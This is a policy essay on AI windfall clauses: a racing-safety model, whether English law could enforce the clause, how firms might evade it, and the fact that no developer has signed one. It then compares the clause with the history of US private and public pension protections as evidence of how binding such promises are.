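Suppose e is 0.5, the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, its closest rival can overtake it by choosing safety just below s − 0.2, which gives the rival an expected payoff just below s − 0.2. If the rival accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.5s. Overtaking is better for the rival whenever s is above 0.4, so the leader lowers its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

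Now suppose the winner must donate part of the prize. Each firm would rather keep its own winnings, but would prefer that a rival's winnings go to a good cause than stay with the rival. The donation therefore narrows the gap between winning and losing, which gives the rival less reason to take risks to get ahead. If firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, a pledge of about 65% of the prize is enough for the leader to choose full safety without being overtaken. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87 and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.70, so both want the clause.

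But a 65% pledge is far larger than anything in the illustrative schedule. If the winner gave away only 10.5% of the prize, as the firm in the table does, the leader's safety would rise from 0.40 to 0.44.

In the version that Bova and colleagues studied, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to bind itself alone. They found that firms would often agree even to give away the whole prize. In their main example, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead will both sign as long as they think the donation is no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, such as when there are more competitors, because they have more to gain from avoiding a disaster.

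Bova and colleagues also asked whether firms would want to leave the clause once they learned each other's capabilities, and concluded that they rarely would. The leader might want to negotiate a smaller pledge, but it would usually prefer the existing clause to none, because without one it would have to cut back on safety again.

This conclusion looks too strong. A leader that is far enough ahead would choose full safety anyway, so it gets nothing in return for its donation. In the paper's two-firm example, each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and a lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety. The leader is at least that far ahead in about 56% of races. In those races, it would prefer to have no clause unless it values the donation as highly as its own profits.

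All of these results assume that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues discuss the danger that it won't, but their model doesn't let it refuse. In the example above, a winner that had already avoided disaster could keep the full prize of 1 instead of 0.87. If its rival expected this, the clause would not make losing any better, and the leader would have to go back to a safety level of 0.4. An unenforceable clause would therefore fail to make the race safer even before anyone broke it. Bova and colleagues reply that firms have a powerful incentive to make the clause binding because they have so much to gain from a credible one, but firms may still be unable to do so.

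*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a later model, also finds that sharing the prize removes the pressure to deploy dangerous AI early, but it assumes that the losing firm gets half of the prize. A windfall clause would give the money to the public, so it would reassure a rival only to the extent that the rival cares about the public.

### What a court could order

English law is a useful test of whether anyone could enforce the clause, because Google DeepMind is an English company and businesses around the world choose English law for their contracts. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the lack of good remedies as the most serious problem. The student is not a practising lawyer, but the difficulties the post raises follow from ordinary rules of contract.

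A firm might break the contract years before any windfall by selling its most promising technology to a company that hasn't signed. English courts try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. When the loss depends on events that may never happen, the judge estimates their chances, but awards nothing for "remote speculation". A judge might well consider profits of 1% of world output too speculative. The firm could quote the board papers it used to justify signing, which would have stressed how unlikely a windfall was.

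If the firm has earned the windfall and refuses to pay, the loss is easy to calculate. But the court would ordinarily order the firm to pay only what it owed, plus interest and legal costs. With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, even a small chance of winning would make it worthwhile for the firm to go to court. The contract could require a much larger payment for a breach, like the deposits that economists recommend, but English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interests.

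A court can also order a party to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. Judges usually refuse if money would be an adequate remedy, and most versions of the clause are promises to pay money. Judges also won't order it for a promise that is purely a gift, so the distributor would need to provide something in return, such as help with the firm's other charitable giving.

Drafters could try to solve the problem of speculative damages by having both sides agree in the contract that a windfall is a realistic possibility. But a judge might treat this as a disguised penalty, because the firm could owe billions for breaking a contract that would probably never have required it to pay anything. It would also be hard to reconcile with the argument that the directors may sign because a windfall is so unlikely. A panel of experts could instead estimate the chances of a windfall,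 and courts rarely overturn such decisions. However, the firm would want sceptics on the panel and would know more about its own technology than any of the experts.

A promise of shares looks stronger, because English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something that the other party can't buy elsewhere. By default, creating a new class of shares requires 75% of shareholders' votes. That would be easy at DeepMind, which Alphabet wholly owns, but could be difficult at a company with many investors.

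Good faith is another weak point. No contract can list every trick a firm might use, so the distributor would want the firm to have a general duty to respect the agreement's purpose. American contract law implies a duty of good faith, but English courts rarely imply one and have often interpreted even written duties narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the purpose at the start of the contract, adding general and specific duties of good faith, and banning particular kinds of behaviour. A ban is easier to enforce because the distributor doesn't have to prove what the firm intended, but it covers only the tricks the drafters thought of. A firm that wanted the contract to be enforceable could also choose another country's law to govern it.

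Getting every developer to sign, as Bova and colleagues propose, could cause a problem under competition law. If the UK regulator found that the developers were restricting competition, their agreements would be void and each could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A developer with a windfall might prefer to pay the fine and be free of the clause. The law student thought such a ruling unlikely, but still advised signatories not to publicise the clause loudly or encourage rivals to join. Following that advice would lose them much of the public goodwill that is supposed to make signing worthwhile.

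### Ways around the clause

Paying out the windfall as dividends is probably the least promising way to avoid the clause. The contract can measure profits before dividends, and both Delaware and English law restrict what a company may pay its shareholders. A Delaware company, for example, must account for its debts first, which would include a binding obligation to the distributor.

A firm could also try to move its profits into a subsidiary or put itself under a new foreign parent company, as some American firms have done to reduce their taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. They would also choose courts with a wide reach. Relocation doesn't cancel a contract, but the distributor would still need to find a country that would enforce a judgment and where the firm held enough assets.

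Selling the technology is a more serious threat. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would lose out unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the firm, because the proceeds would count as profits and the distributor would get its share of them. But this assumes that the price reflects the technology's real value. Suppose the controlling shareholder privately believes that one division is about to produce a windfall. The firm sells that division to a company that hasn't signed the clause, in exchange for shares in the buyer, then passes those shares on to its own shareholders. If few other people see the division's potential, the recorded price is low and the firm owes little or nothing. When the windfall comes, the same shareholders benefit through the buyer, which isn't bound by the clause.

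English courts can undo some sales that are meant to cheat creditors, but the distributor would have to show that the price was far too low, which means proving that a windfall was likely. Courts also won't usually take the technology away from a buyer who acted in good faith. The contract could require the firm to give notice before any transfer, so the distributor had time to ask a court to block it. This would work only if the firm complied, since it can transfer intellectual property almost instantly.

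Without hiding anything, a firm could keep its reported profits low for years by spending most of its income on new data centres and research, even as its share price soared. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest tying payments to the firm's market value instead of its profits, because market value is harder to push down without angering shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

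Proposed safeguards against a firm powerful enough to bribe or threaten its enforcers include making it pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures would make a lawsuit fairer, but they wouldn't help much if the firm no longer had to obey the court.

Political pressure might still persuade a firm to share a windfall, even without a windfall clause. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo. Worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

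### Has anyone signed?

As of late 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Windfall Clause*, still called it a "proposed mechanism" in May 2025, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes the related Windfall Trust as a proposal. A developer could have signed in secret, but it would have gained no public goodwill by doing so. Even OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report, has not announced signing one.

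Developers have offered alternatives, including Anthropic's new fund and OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund, which would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that the companies had not settled how their plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

The leading developers may have missed the time when signing was cheap. Pollard and Grantham-Philips noted that Anthropic's valuation had reached nearly $1 trillion earlier in 2026, so a very large profit no longer seems so remote. If a developer now expected a 10% chance of earning the windfall in O'Keefe and colleagues' example in ten years, the expected cost of signing would be about $170 billion instead of $650 million. Its directors would find it much harder to defend that as a reasonable gift. A small start-up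 could still sign cheaply, but it is also much less likely to earn the windfall.

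## Company pensions and retiree health care: the same employers under different rules

Nobody has signed a windfall clause, so nobody can check how well one works, but company pensions have a long record. American employers have promised many of the same workers both a pension and help with medical bills in retirement. Since 1974, federal law has protected the pensions far more strongly than the health benefits. Comparing the two is one of the better ways to see what legal protection adds to an employer's promise.

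### Studebaker's pensions

In December 1963 the carmaker Studebaker closed its factory in South Bend, Indiana, and the next year it ended the pension plan for its hourly workers. The plan covered roughly 10,500 people and owed $15 million more than it held, according to PBS's *Five Moments that Shaped the 401(k)*. Each person's payout depended mostly on age.

| Group | People | Share of pension received |
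|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over, including those already retired | about 3,600 | All of it |
| Aged 40 to 59, with at least ten years' service | about 4,000 | About 15% |
| Younger workers with less than ten years' service | about 2,900 | Nothing |

According to ASPPA, an association of pension professionals, workers in the middle group were on average 52 years old and had worked at Studebaker for 23 years. Assuming the whole shortfall fell on this group, a typical worker had earned a pension worth about $4,400 and received a cheque for about $660.

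Studebaker didn't break its contract by doing this. Under the plan's terms, workers could claim benefits only from the pension fund, so when it ran out, they couldn't collect the rest from the company. The terms also gave priority to retired workers and those old enough to retire, and everyone else shared what was left.

The fund was short because Studebaker's plan, like most at the time, gave workers credit for years they had worked before it began. The company was paying off the cost of those years over decades, and it owed more each time it agreed to raise pensions. Its payments would have closed the gap if Studebaker had stayed in business long enough.

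Studebaker had already ended the pension plan at its Packard division in 1958, and workers there got less than those at South Bend did (Wooten, 2001, *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business*). The car workers' union then drew up a proposal for pension insurance, which it had ready when the South Bend plant closed. Senator Jacob Javits introduced a reform bill in 1967, and Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) in 1974.

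### How ERISA protects a pension

ERISA doesn't require private employers to offer pensions, but those that do must follow a set of rules, each of which guards against a different way the money could be lost. The law doesn't cover government pensions.

The vesting rules limit how long an employer can make workers wait for a right to benefits that they keep even if they leave. Before ERISA, a company could require twenty or thirty years of service and dismiss someone just short of it. A traditional pension must now vest completely after five years, or in stages between the third year and the seventh.

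Vesting alone would have done little for Studebaker's middle group, because those workers already had vested rights under the plan, but the fund did not have enough money to cover them. ERISA therefore makes employers contribute each year towards the benefits workers are currently earning and pay off any shortfall on a schedule. This stops managers from promising generous pensions and leaving their successors to find the money.

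The employer must also keep the assets in a trust, separate from its own. It can't spend them on its business, and its creditors can't take them if it goes bankrupt. The people who manage the trust have a fiduciary duty to act solely in the interest of the workers and retirees, and can be personally liable if they don't. With few exceptions, they can't put more than 10% of a traditional pension plan's assets into the employer's own shares and property. Without this limit, a fund could be full of the employer's shares and lose its value just when the employer failed.

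Another rule forbids an employer from amending the plan in a way that cuts benefits workers have already earned through their service. Without it, an employer could leave the fund untouched but change the formula used to calculate each worker's benefits. Workers can enforce all these rules themselves because ERISA lets them sue in federal court.

Finally, ERISA created a public insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), for when an employer fails and the fund is still short. Employers pay premiums to the PBGC, which takes over plans that end without enough money and pays the pensions up to a legal limit. Dhillon (2026), the PBGC's director, gave that limit as $93,477 a year for someone who retires at 65 from a single company's plan. Most workers whose plans the PBGC has taken over get everything they had earned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit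 Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026).

Each of these protections can help when another falls short. If an employer skips its contributions, the insurer pays. If the insurer's limit is too low for a well-paid worker, the assets in the trust may still cover some of the rest. None of them depends on the employer wanting to protect its reputation, which a bankrupt company has little reason to do.

### The benefit ERISA left out

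Many large employers also promised to pay for retired workers' health care. This was worth a great deal to people who retired before they could get Medicare, the federal health insurance that starts at 65. ERISA covers these health plans too, but exempts them from its vesting and funding rules. An employer can therefore change or end them at any time unless it has signed a contract not to.

Fiduciary duties don't fill this gap. Mondaq's *PepsiCo ERISA Litigation and Modification to Retiree Health Benefits Programs* explains that an employer owes workers a fiduciary duty when it administers a plan's assets, but not when it decides to amend the plan. The employer must therefore run the existing plan in workers' interests, but can replace it with a worse one next year. Similarly, an AI developer that can revise its safety framework on its own can follow the current version and later weaken it.

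About two-thirds of large American firms that offered health benefits extended them to retirees in 1988. KFF's *Section 11* (2023), which draws on the health research group's yearly survey of employers, reported that the share had fallen to 29% by 2020 and to 21% in 2022 and 2023. KFF's *Section 11* (2024), which counts firms with 200 or more workers, put it at 24% in 2024. These figures overstate coverage, because a firm counts even if it covers only some of its retirees. Mercer's *The surprising impact of offering retiree medical benefits* (2025) found that by 2023 only 17% of employers with at least 500 workers had a retiree plan open to new hires for the years before Medicare eligibility, and 13% had one for the years after.

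A company that stops offering retiree health care to new hires hasn't taken anything from them, so the falling share of firms offering the benefit doesn't measure how many promises were broken. The lawsuits are better evidence, because they involve people who had already retired.

In 2000 M&G Polymers bought a polyester plant in West Virginia and signed an agreement with the union that covered both pensions and insurance. Retirees who were old enough and had worked long enough would "receive a full Company contribution" towards their health care. The agreement was up for renegotiation after three years. In December 2006 the company announced that retirees would have to start paying part of the cost, and about 500 of them sued. The agreement did not state outright whether the health care would last for life, according to OnLabor's *Determining Whether Retiree Benefits Vest for Life*.

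The retirees won in the lower courts. Since the 1983 case *Yard-Man*, the federal appeals court for their region had tended to assume that a union contract gave retirees health care for life unless evidence showed otherwise. It reasoned that workers were unlikely to leave such a benefit to future negotiations, because the union would have no duty to bargain for people who had already retired.

In 2015 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *M&G Polymers v. Tackett*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that the approach put "a thumb on the scale" for retirees. The appeals court had relied on its own guesses about what unions and employers wanted, without evidence from the industry. Under ordinary contract law, obligations normally end when the agreement does, and courts should be slow to read an ambiguous document as a promise of lifetime benefits.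 The justices sent the case back for the lower court to reread the contract without the assumption.

Three years later, in *CNH Industrial N.V., et al. v. Jack Reese, et al* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court had to repeat itself. Retirees from CNH, a maker of farm and construction machinery, were covered by a 1998 agreement that expired in May 2004 and did not specify whether their health care would continue. The appeals court no longer presumed that it would, but it used its old reasoning to call the contract ambiguous, then looked at evidence outside the contract and found for the retirees. A dissenting judge called this "*Yard-Man* re-born". The Supreme Court reversed the decision, writing that if the two sides had meant the benefits to last for life, "they easily could have said so in the text."

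Employers and unions can still create a lifetime right by writing one into the contract, but under the two cases, it is up to the beneficiary to get it in writing. The Court said it was applying ordinary contract law, so a charity that relied on an AI developer's open-ended promise to "provide" something might face the same difficulty, even if everyone involved had expected the promise to last.

M&G's retirees had pensions and health benefits from the same employer, and their union had negotiated both. The company could start charging for the health care just by announcing it. To cut the pensions they had already earned, it would have needed something like the bankruptcy proceedings in which United Airlines terminated its pension plans in 2005.

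### United Airlines and the limits of the law

United went bankrupt in December 2002. On May 10, 2005, a judge approved the end of its four pension plans, which covered 121,500 people. The plans held roughly $7 billion and owed $16.8 billion, a shortfall of $9.8 billion. The PBGC was responsible for $6.6 billion of the shortfall, and workers and retirees stood to lose the other $3.2 billion. According to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, that loss consisted of benefits above the insurance limit and recent increases that the insurance didn't yet fully cover.

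For each dollar the plans owed, the trust paid 42 cents, the insurer paid 39 cents, and 19 cents was lost. That total of 81 cents was far more than the 15 cents Studebaker's middle group received. Losses varied widely, however. Pilots had the biggest pensions, and the law then required them to retire at 60, but the insurer paid at most $45,613 a year to someone retiring at 65 and less to anyone younger. United's conduct was legal, though one retired pilot quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Insurer to Take Over United Airlines Pension Plans* said it seemed "immoral and unethical, if not illegal."

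The funding rules should have prevented a gap this large but didn't. According to the Society of Actuaries, United had earlier improved benefits in two of the plans, which increased their shortfall. By 2005 the company had missed more than $800 million in required contributions. A legal duty to pay is of limited use once a company has run out of money, and the rules had let the plans become badly underfunded before United reached that point. Congress tightened the rules in 2006. Employers now generally have to make up shortfalls faster, and a badly underfunded plan can't raise its benefits unless the employer pays for the increase.

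United became profitable again after its bankruptcy, but it did not take back its pension plans. The PBGC had settled its claims in the bankruptcy for securities and other assets worth about $1.6 billion, and it passed some of this on to the plans' members. Many people have since contacted the PBGC wanting United to take the plans back, and the PBGC answers that nobody can force the airline to do so. This is an uncomfortable precedent for a windfall promise, because a company could escape its obligations in a bad year and still owe nothing after becoming enormously profitable, unless the agreement said that the obligation would revive.

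The pension plans of United and US Airways together cost the insurer $9.7 billion and their members $5.3 billion, according to *Commercial Aviation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The insurer ended fiscal year 2005 with a deficit of $22.8 billion, the Associated Press reported in *U.S. Pension Agency Warns on Liabilities*.

### How insurance tempts a firm to underfund

Insurance helped make such losses larger, because it leaves a struggling company with less to gain from being careful. Suppose a failing airline's pension plan owes $100 million and holds $80 million, and the airline can't make up any shortfall. If the plan keeps the money in safe bonds, the insurer must pay $20 million.

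Now suppose the plan instead buys risky shares that are equally likely to leave it with $110 million or $50 million, which still averages $80 million. If the shares do well, the plan can pay everyone and has $10 million left over, which reduces what the airline must contribute later. If they do badly, the insurer pays $50 million. The insurer's expected cost rises from $20 million to $25 million, and the airline gains an expected $5 million at the insurer's expense.

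A company short of cash faces the same temptation when it sets wages, because it can offer workers better pensions instead of a pay rise. Insurance gives the workers less reason to ask whether the company is likely to survive, and gives the company less reason to set money aside.

Congress anticipated some of this. The insurance phases in coverage of a benefit increase over five years, which is why some of United's recent improvements were lost. Underfunded plans also pay higher premiums, but the premium doesn't depend on how likely the employer is to go bankrupt, so a weak company pays the same as a strong one with an equally large shortfall. It is hard to say how much of United's shortfall came from this temptation, since falling share prices and the collapse in air travel after September 2001 would have hurt a careful airline too.

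The insurer has also recovered. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had a surplus of $64.9 billion at the end of September 2025, so the temptation hasn't made pension insurance unworkable.

### Freezing a pension

A healthy company can also reduce its workers' eventual pensions without filing for bankruptcy. ERISA protects the benefits a worker has already accrued, but an employer may "freeze" a plan so that no one accrues more.

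Suppose a 45-year-old has worked for a company for 20 years and earns $60,000. Her plan pays 1.5% of her final salary for each year of service, so she has accrued a pension of $18,000 a year. If she stayed until 65 and her salary rose to $100,000, she would get $60,000 a year under the current plan, but only $18,000 if the company froze it today.

Most of the difference is for work she hasn't done yet, which she might do somewhere else for a better benefit. But $12,000 a year of it is for the 20 years she has already worked. Those years would have brought her $30,000 a year if the plan had continued, because the formula would have used her final salary. She may have taken the job, or turned down others, with that in mind. The law treats the $12,000 as something she hoped for, and the company owes her nothing for it.

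A promise by an AI developer could have the same gap. If a developer pledged the public a share of each year's profits, but the public's right to that share vested only at the end of the year, the developer could legally cancel the pledge just before its first year of enormous profits.

### When many employers share a plan

About 11 million Americans are in multi-employer plans, which a union and many companies in the same industry run together. These plans are common in trucking and construction, where people change employers often. Sharing a plan protects workers if one company fails, but the surviving companies then have to support that company's retirees as well as their own, so if the industry shrinks, each failure makes the next more likely.

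The insurance for these plans pays far less. For each year of service, it covers all of the first $11 of a worker's monthly benefit and 75% of the next $33, or at most $35.75 a month. For a worker with 30 years of service, the limit is $12,870 a year, less than a seventh of the limit for a single company's plan, and it doesn't rise with inflation.

By 2014 some large multi-employer plans were heading for insolvency, and the separate PBGC fund that insured such plans looked likely to run out too. Congress responded by letting the most troubled plans cut vested benefits, an exception to the rule against cutting accrued pensions that ERISA had set forty years earlier. The argument for the exception was that a plan that cut everyone's pension early might avoid running out of money and leaving its younger members with almost nothing. The best-known applicant, Central States, a fund for truck drivers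 and other workers, applied in 2015, and the Treasury turned it down the following year.

In 2021 Congress changed course and let troubled plans apply for taxpayer-funded grants large enough to pay full benefits through 2051. The plans would never have to repay the money. The grants were the first taxpayers' money the insurer had received, according to the PBGC Office of Inspector General. Legis1 (2026) put the total at about $77.9 billion by May 15, 2026, for 161 plans with 1.8 million members, or roughly $43,000 per member. Central States alone received nearly $36 billion.

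The total cost may still rise slightly. In 2025 a federal appeals court opened the programme to plans that had already terminated, and BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that an estimated 123 of them could apply. The insurer projects a total of $79.1 billion, according to the actuarial firm Milliman. Plans have until December 31, 2026, to submit revised applications.

Most of these members kept their full pensions, but ERISA's protections weren't enough to secure them. Congress had shown that it could undo vesting, and the insurance fund was nearly empty. The pensioners were a large, organised group who knew what they stood to lose, and they had the political strength to persuade Congress to spend other people's money on them. The beneficiaries of an AI windfall would lack that political strength.

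### How much of the difference comes from the law?

The law protected pensions and not retiree health care, but that alone doesn't explain why pensions survived and retiree health care declined. The two benefits also differ in what they cost. An employer that promises a pension of $18,000 a year knows roughly what it will owe, but one that promises to pay for health care doesn't know what drugs and operations will cost in thirty years. The average yearly premium for a family health plan at work rose from $5,791 in 1999 to $26,993 in 2025 (Claxton, Rae and colleagues, 2025, *Employer Health Benefits 2025 Annual Survey*), while consumer prices only about doubled. These premiums are mostly for current workers, but retirees need the same kinds of care and usually more of it.

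Congress left health plans out of the vesting rules partly because their costs were hard to predict. If it had required lifetime health benefits to vest, employers might have stopped offering them decades earlier.

Accounting changes also mattered. Mercer dates the retreat from retiree health care to 1993, when employers had to start treating it as deferred pay and recording the cost as workers earned it. That gave companies a reason to stop promising the benefit even though their legal obligations hadn't changed. Medicare probably also makes it easier for employers to drop their plans for retirees over 65, because those retirees still have insurance.

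So the fall from two-thirds of large firms to a quarter is weak evidence about the law. The M&G case is better evidence, because the employer and the retirees were the same for both benefits. Rising medical costs can explain why M&G wanted its retirees to pay more. But employers have often wanted to spend less on pensions too, and they have had to go through bankruptcy to cut pensions already earned. The legal difference looks decisive in M&G's case, although one case can't show how often it is decisive.

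### Stronger promises, but fewer of them

Private employers have largely stopped offering traditional pensions. Into the early 1980s, these plans covered about 85% of private-sector employees who had any pension at all, according to NAPA's *ERISA's role in demise of DB plans*. Employers have since ended the plans, frozen them or closed them to new hires. By the mid-2020s, only about one in seven private-sector workers had access to one.

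Most companies replaced traditional pensions with defined-contribution plans, such as the 401(k). The employer pays into an account in the worker's name, and the worker lives on whatever the account is worth at retirement. The employer doesn't promise any particular amount, so the worker bears the risk that share prices fall or that the money runs out in old age.

ERISA probably contributed to this by making traditional pensions more expensive and harder to get out of, which gave cautious companies more reason not to offer them. But unionised manufacturing also shrank, people lived longer, and a 1978 change in tax law made the 401(k) possible. Employers also stopped offering retiree health care, even though they could withdraw it almost whenever they liked. Strict enforcement therefore can't be the whole reason that companies promise less than they used to, and letting them withdraw benefits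 easily doesn't seem to keep them offering those benefits.

The defined-contribution plan also helps workers because it leaves the employer very few promises to break. Once the money is in the account and has vested, the worker keeps it even if the company goes bankrupt or changes its mind. An AI developer that gave shares to an independent body today would put the public in a similar position, including the risk that the shares would turn out to be worth little.

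## Government pensions and state benefits: what was cut when money ran short

ERISA doesn't cover the pensions of teachers, police officers and other state and local employees, and the PBGC doesn't insure them. These workers rely mainly on state law, which the legislature that promised the pensions can usually change. After the 2008 financial crisis left pension funds short of money, many legislatures changed the law, and workers and retirees sued.

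### Three kinds of legal protection

The US Constitution's Contracts Clause forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts. Under the test set out in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Justus v. State* (2014), a pensioner must first prove that she has a contract, and then that the new law substantially impairs it. The state can still win if the change was reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. Courts are supposed to be sceptical when a state tries to escape its own debts because, as the US Supreme Court observed in 1977, a government "can always find a use for extra money."

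Some states also protect pensions in their constitutions, which a legislature can't change by an ordinary vote. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Legal Protections for State Pension and Retiree Health Benefits* counted eight states that rely entirely on such a clause. *COLA Cuts in State/Local Pensions* (Munnell, Aubry and Cafarelli, 2014) reported that the clauses in Illinois and New York protect both the pension a worker has already earned and the terms on which she will earn more, while Michigan's protects only the pension she has already earned.

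The third kind of protection comes from judges. Under the "California rule", a public employee has a contractual right to the pension formula from her first day at work. If the legislature makes the formula worse for existing workers, it should give them "comparable new advantages". This goes well beyond ERISA, which lets a private company freeze its plan without offering anything in return.

Twelve states have adopted some form of the rule, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. Monahan (2012) explained in *Statutes as Contracts* that courts found these contracts in the statutes that set up the pension systems, so later courts can also read the statutes more narrowly. California's judges have begun to allow more exceptions. In *Alameda County Deputy Sheriff's Assn. v. Alameda County Employees' Retirement Assn.* (2020), the California Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped county employees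 from inflating the pay used to calculate their pensions, for example by cashing in large amounts of unused leave. The court reasoned that paying workers to give up a loophole would defeat the purpose of closing it.

### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois had promised employees hired before 2011 a pension that would grow by 3% every year after they retired. By June 2013 its five state pension funds held only 41.1% of the money they needed. That December the legislature passed a law that reduced these employees' pensions, partly by raising the retirement age for younger workers by up to five years and replacing the 3% increase with a less generous formula. One of the bill's chief sponsors expected it to shrink the shortfall by $21.4 billion.

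The Illinois constitution provides that pension benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired." The state's lawyers barely disputed that the new law diminished them. They argued instead that every state keeps an emergency power to override contracts for the public good, and that Illinois's finances had become bad enough to justify using it.

In the Illinois Supreme Court's *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015), all seven justices rejected this argument and struck down the whole law. They held that the clause contains no exception for emergencies. They added that the state would have lost even under the more forgiving Contracts Clause test, because the legislature had caused most of the crisis and had other ways to deal with it, such as spreading the payments over a longer period or raising taxes. Instead, it had let a temporary income tax increase lapse during the case. Skeel (2015), a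 law professor, found the ruling surprisingly broad, because it suggested that the state could never reduce the pensions of current workers or retirees, however bad its finances became.

Retirees in Colorado lost a lawsuit over a similar promise. Since 2001 their pensions had grown by 3.5% a year, but in 2010 the legislature limited the increase to 2%. Four retirees argued that they had a right to the old formula for life. The Colorado Supreme Court disagreed, because legislators had changed the formula many times over the previous forty years and had never promised to keep any version of it. Courts presume that a legislature doesn't mean to bind future legislatures unless it makes this clear. As with M&G's retiree health care, the retirees lost because nobody had written down how long the benefit would last.

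A smaller yearly increase leaves a pension much lower after a long retirement. A pension that starts at $30,000 and grows by 3.5% a year reaches about $59,700 after twenty years. At 2% it reaches about $44,600, about a quarter less.

### Why yearly increases were easier to cut

The retirees in Colorado kept their base pensions, the amount each person was due on retirement before any increases. The state's lawyers conceded that the state was contractually bound to pay them. Most other states also protected base pensions more firmly than increases. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that all fifty states protect the pensions workers have already earned in at least some circumstances, though Wyoming does so only if the plan ends, and only as far as the state has funded it. Only five states protected cost-of-living increases for everyone in the plan, and in 27 states no constitutional provision,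 statute or court ruling had settled whether they were protected.

Between 2010 and 2013, 17 states reduced, suspended or ended cost-of-living increases in pensions for current workers, and often for people who had already retired. Munnell and colleagues explained that cutting future increases immediately reduces what a state already owes, while lowering the pensions of people it hasn't hired yet does not. They calculated that ending a 2% yearly increase takes away 15–17% of a retiree's lifetime benefits. Workers or retirees sued in 12 of the 17 states. By 2014 courts had ruled in nine of those states and upheld the cuts in eight. The exception was Washington, whose supreme court later upheld cuts too, according to Business Insurance's *COLA clashes in spotlight as public plans, participants tussle*.

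Some of these cuts were easier to defend than they sound. Many of the states had guaranteed increases of 2.5–3.5% regardless of inflation, so pensions rose in real terms when inflation was low. But the cuts would hurt much more if inflation rose, and some of the affected workers had no Social Security.

Stronger legal protection seems to have deterred some legislatures from making cuts. Munnell, Aubry and Cafarelli's *COLA cuts in state-local pensions* (2016), a later version of the 2014 study, concluded that governments were more likely to cut where pensions had fewer protections, where cost-of-living increases were generous, and where the plan and the government were short of money. The 2014 version had found that the states making cuts were spread evenly across strong and weak legal regimes.

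A constitutional clause can also be changed with the beneficiaries' help. Arizona's courts had repeatedly blocked attempts to reduce retirees' pension increases. By 2015 the pension fund for the state's police officers and firefighters held only 48% of what it owed, and the workers' union leaders went to legislators with a plan to save it. In 2016 voters approved a constitutional amendment by 70% to 30%, and the state replaced the old increases with ones of at most 2% a year. The strong clause still allowed a compromise, but the state needed the workers to agree to it. The public would have similar bargaining power if an AI developer could weaken its commitments only with the consent of a body representing the people those commitments protect.

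### New Jersey's promise to fund its pensions

New Jersey had put too little into its pension funds for years. In 2011 it passed a law giving every member a "contractual right" to the state's yearly contributions, which would rise in steps over seven years until the state was paying the full amount. The law also said that a missed payment would breach that right, so the legislature clearly meant to be bound.

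The state kept to the schedule for two years. Then tax revenue fell short, and in 2014 Governor Chris Christie vetoed new taxes and cut that year's contribution from $2.25 billion to $681 million. Unions and workers sued.

In *Burgos v. State of New Jersey* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled five to two against plaintiffs seeking pension contributions the state had promised. The majority accepted that the legislature had tried to create a contract but held that it had no authority to create one. The state's constitution doesn't allow long-term debts above 1% of the annual budget unless voters approve them. New Jersey adopted this limit in 1844, partly out of concern about burdening future taxpayers, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Surprising Decision in New Jersey Pension Funding Case*. Without a public vote, the promised contributions depended on what each year's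 legislature and governor chose to pay. The majority called the loss of public trust "staggering" but said it couldn't order the state to pay.

The court stressed that it wasn't deciding whether New Jersey had to pay the pensions themselves. A retiree might therefore be entitled to her pension but unable to make the state set aside money for it in advance.

The same 2011 law had also suspended retirees' cost-of-living increases. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the suspension in *Richard W. Berg v. Hon. Christopher J. Christie* (2016), a year after it held in *Burgos* that the law's promise to put money aside for pensions was unenforceable. An earlier statute had given members a "non-forfeitable right" to their benefits, but the court found both sides' readings of that statute reasonable. The retirees therefore lost, because only an unmistakable promise can bind a later legislature.

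*Burgos* shows why anyone relying on an AI developer's promise should check whether the people making it can bind the company. For example, a chief executive's public promise may not bind a future board if the company's rules required shareholder approval and the chief executive made the promise without getting it.

### How underfunding passes the bill to later officeholders

A government that skips a pension contribution can still pay every current retiree, so nobody may notice for decades. Suppose a governor avoids an unpopular tax rise by leaving $1 billion out of the pension fund. Public plans currently assume an average investment return of about 6.9% a year. At that rate, the missing contribution would have grown to $3.8 billion in twenty years. A later governor has to find that money or cut something, and will take the blame either way.

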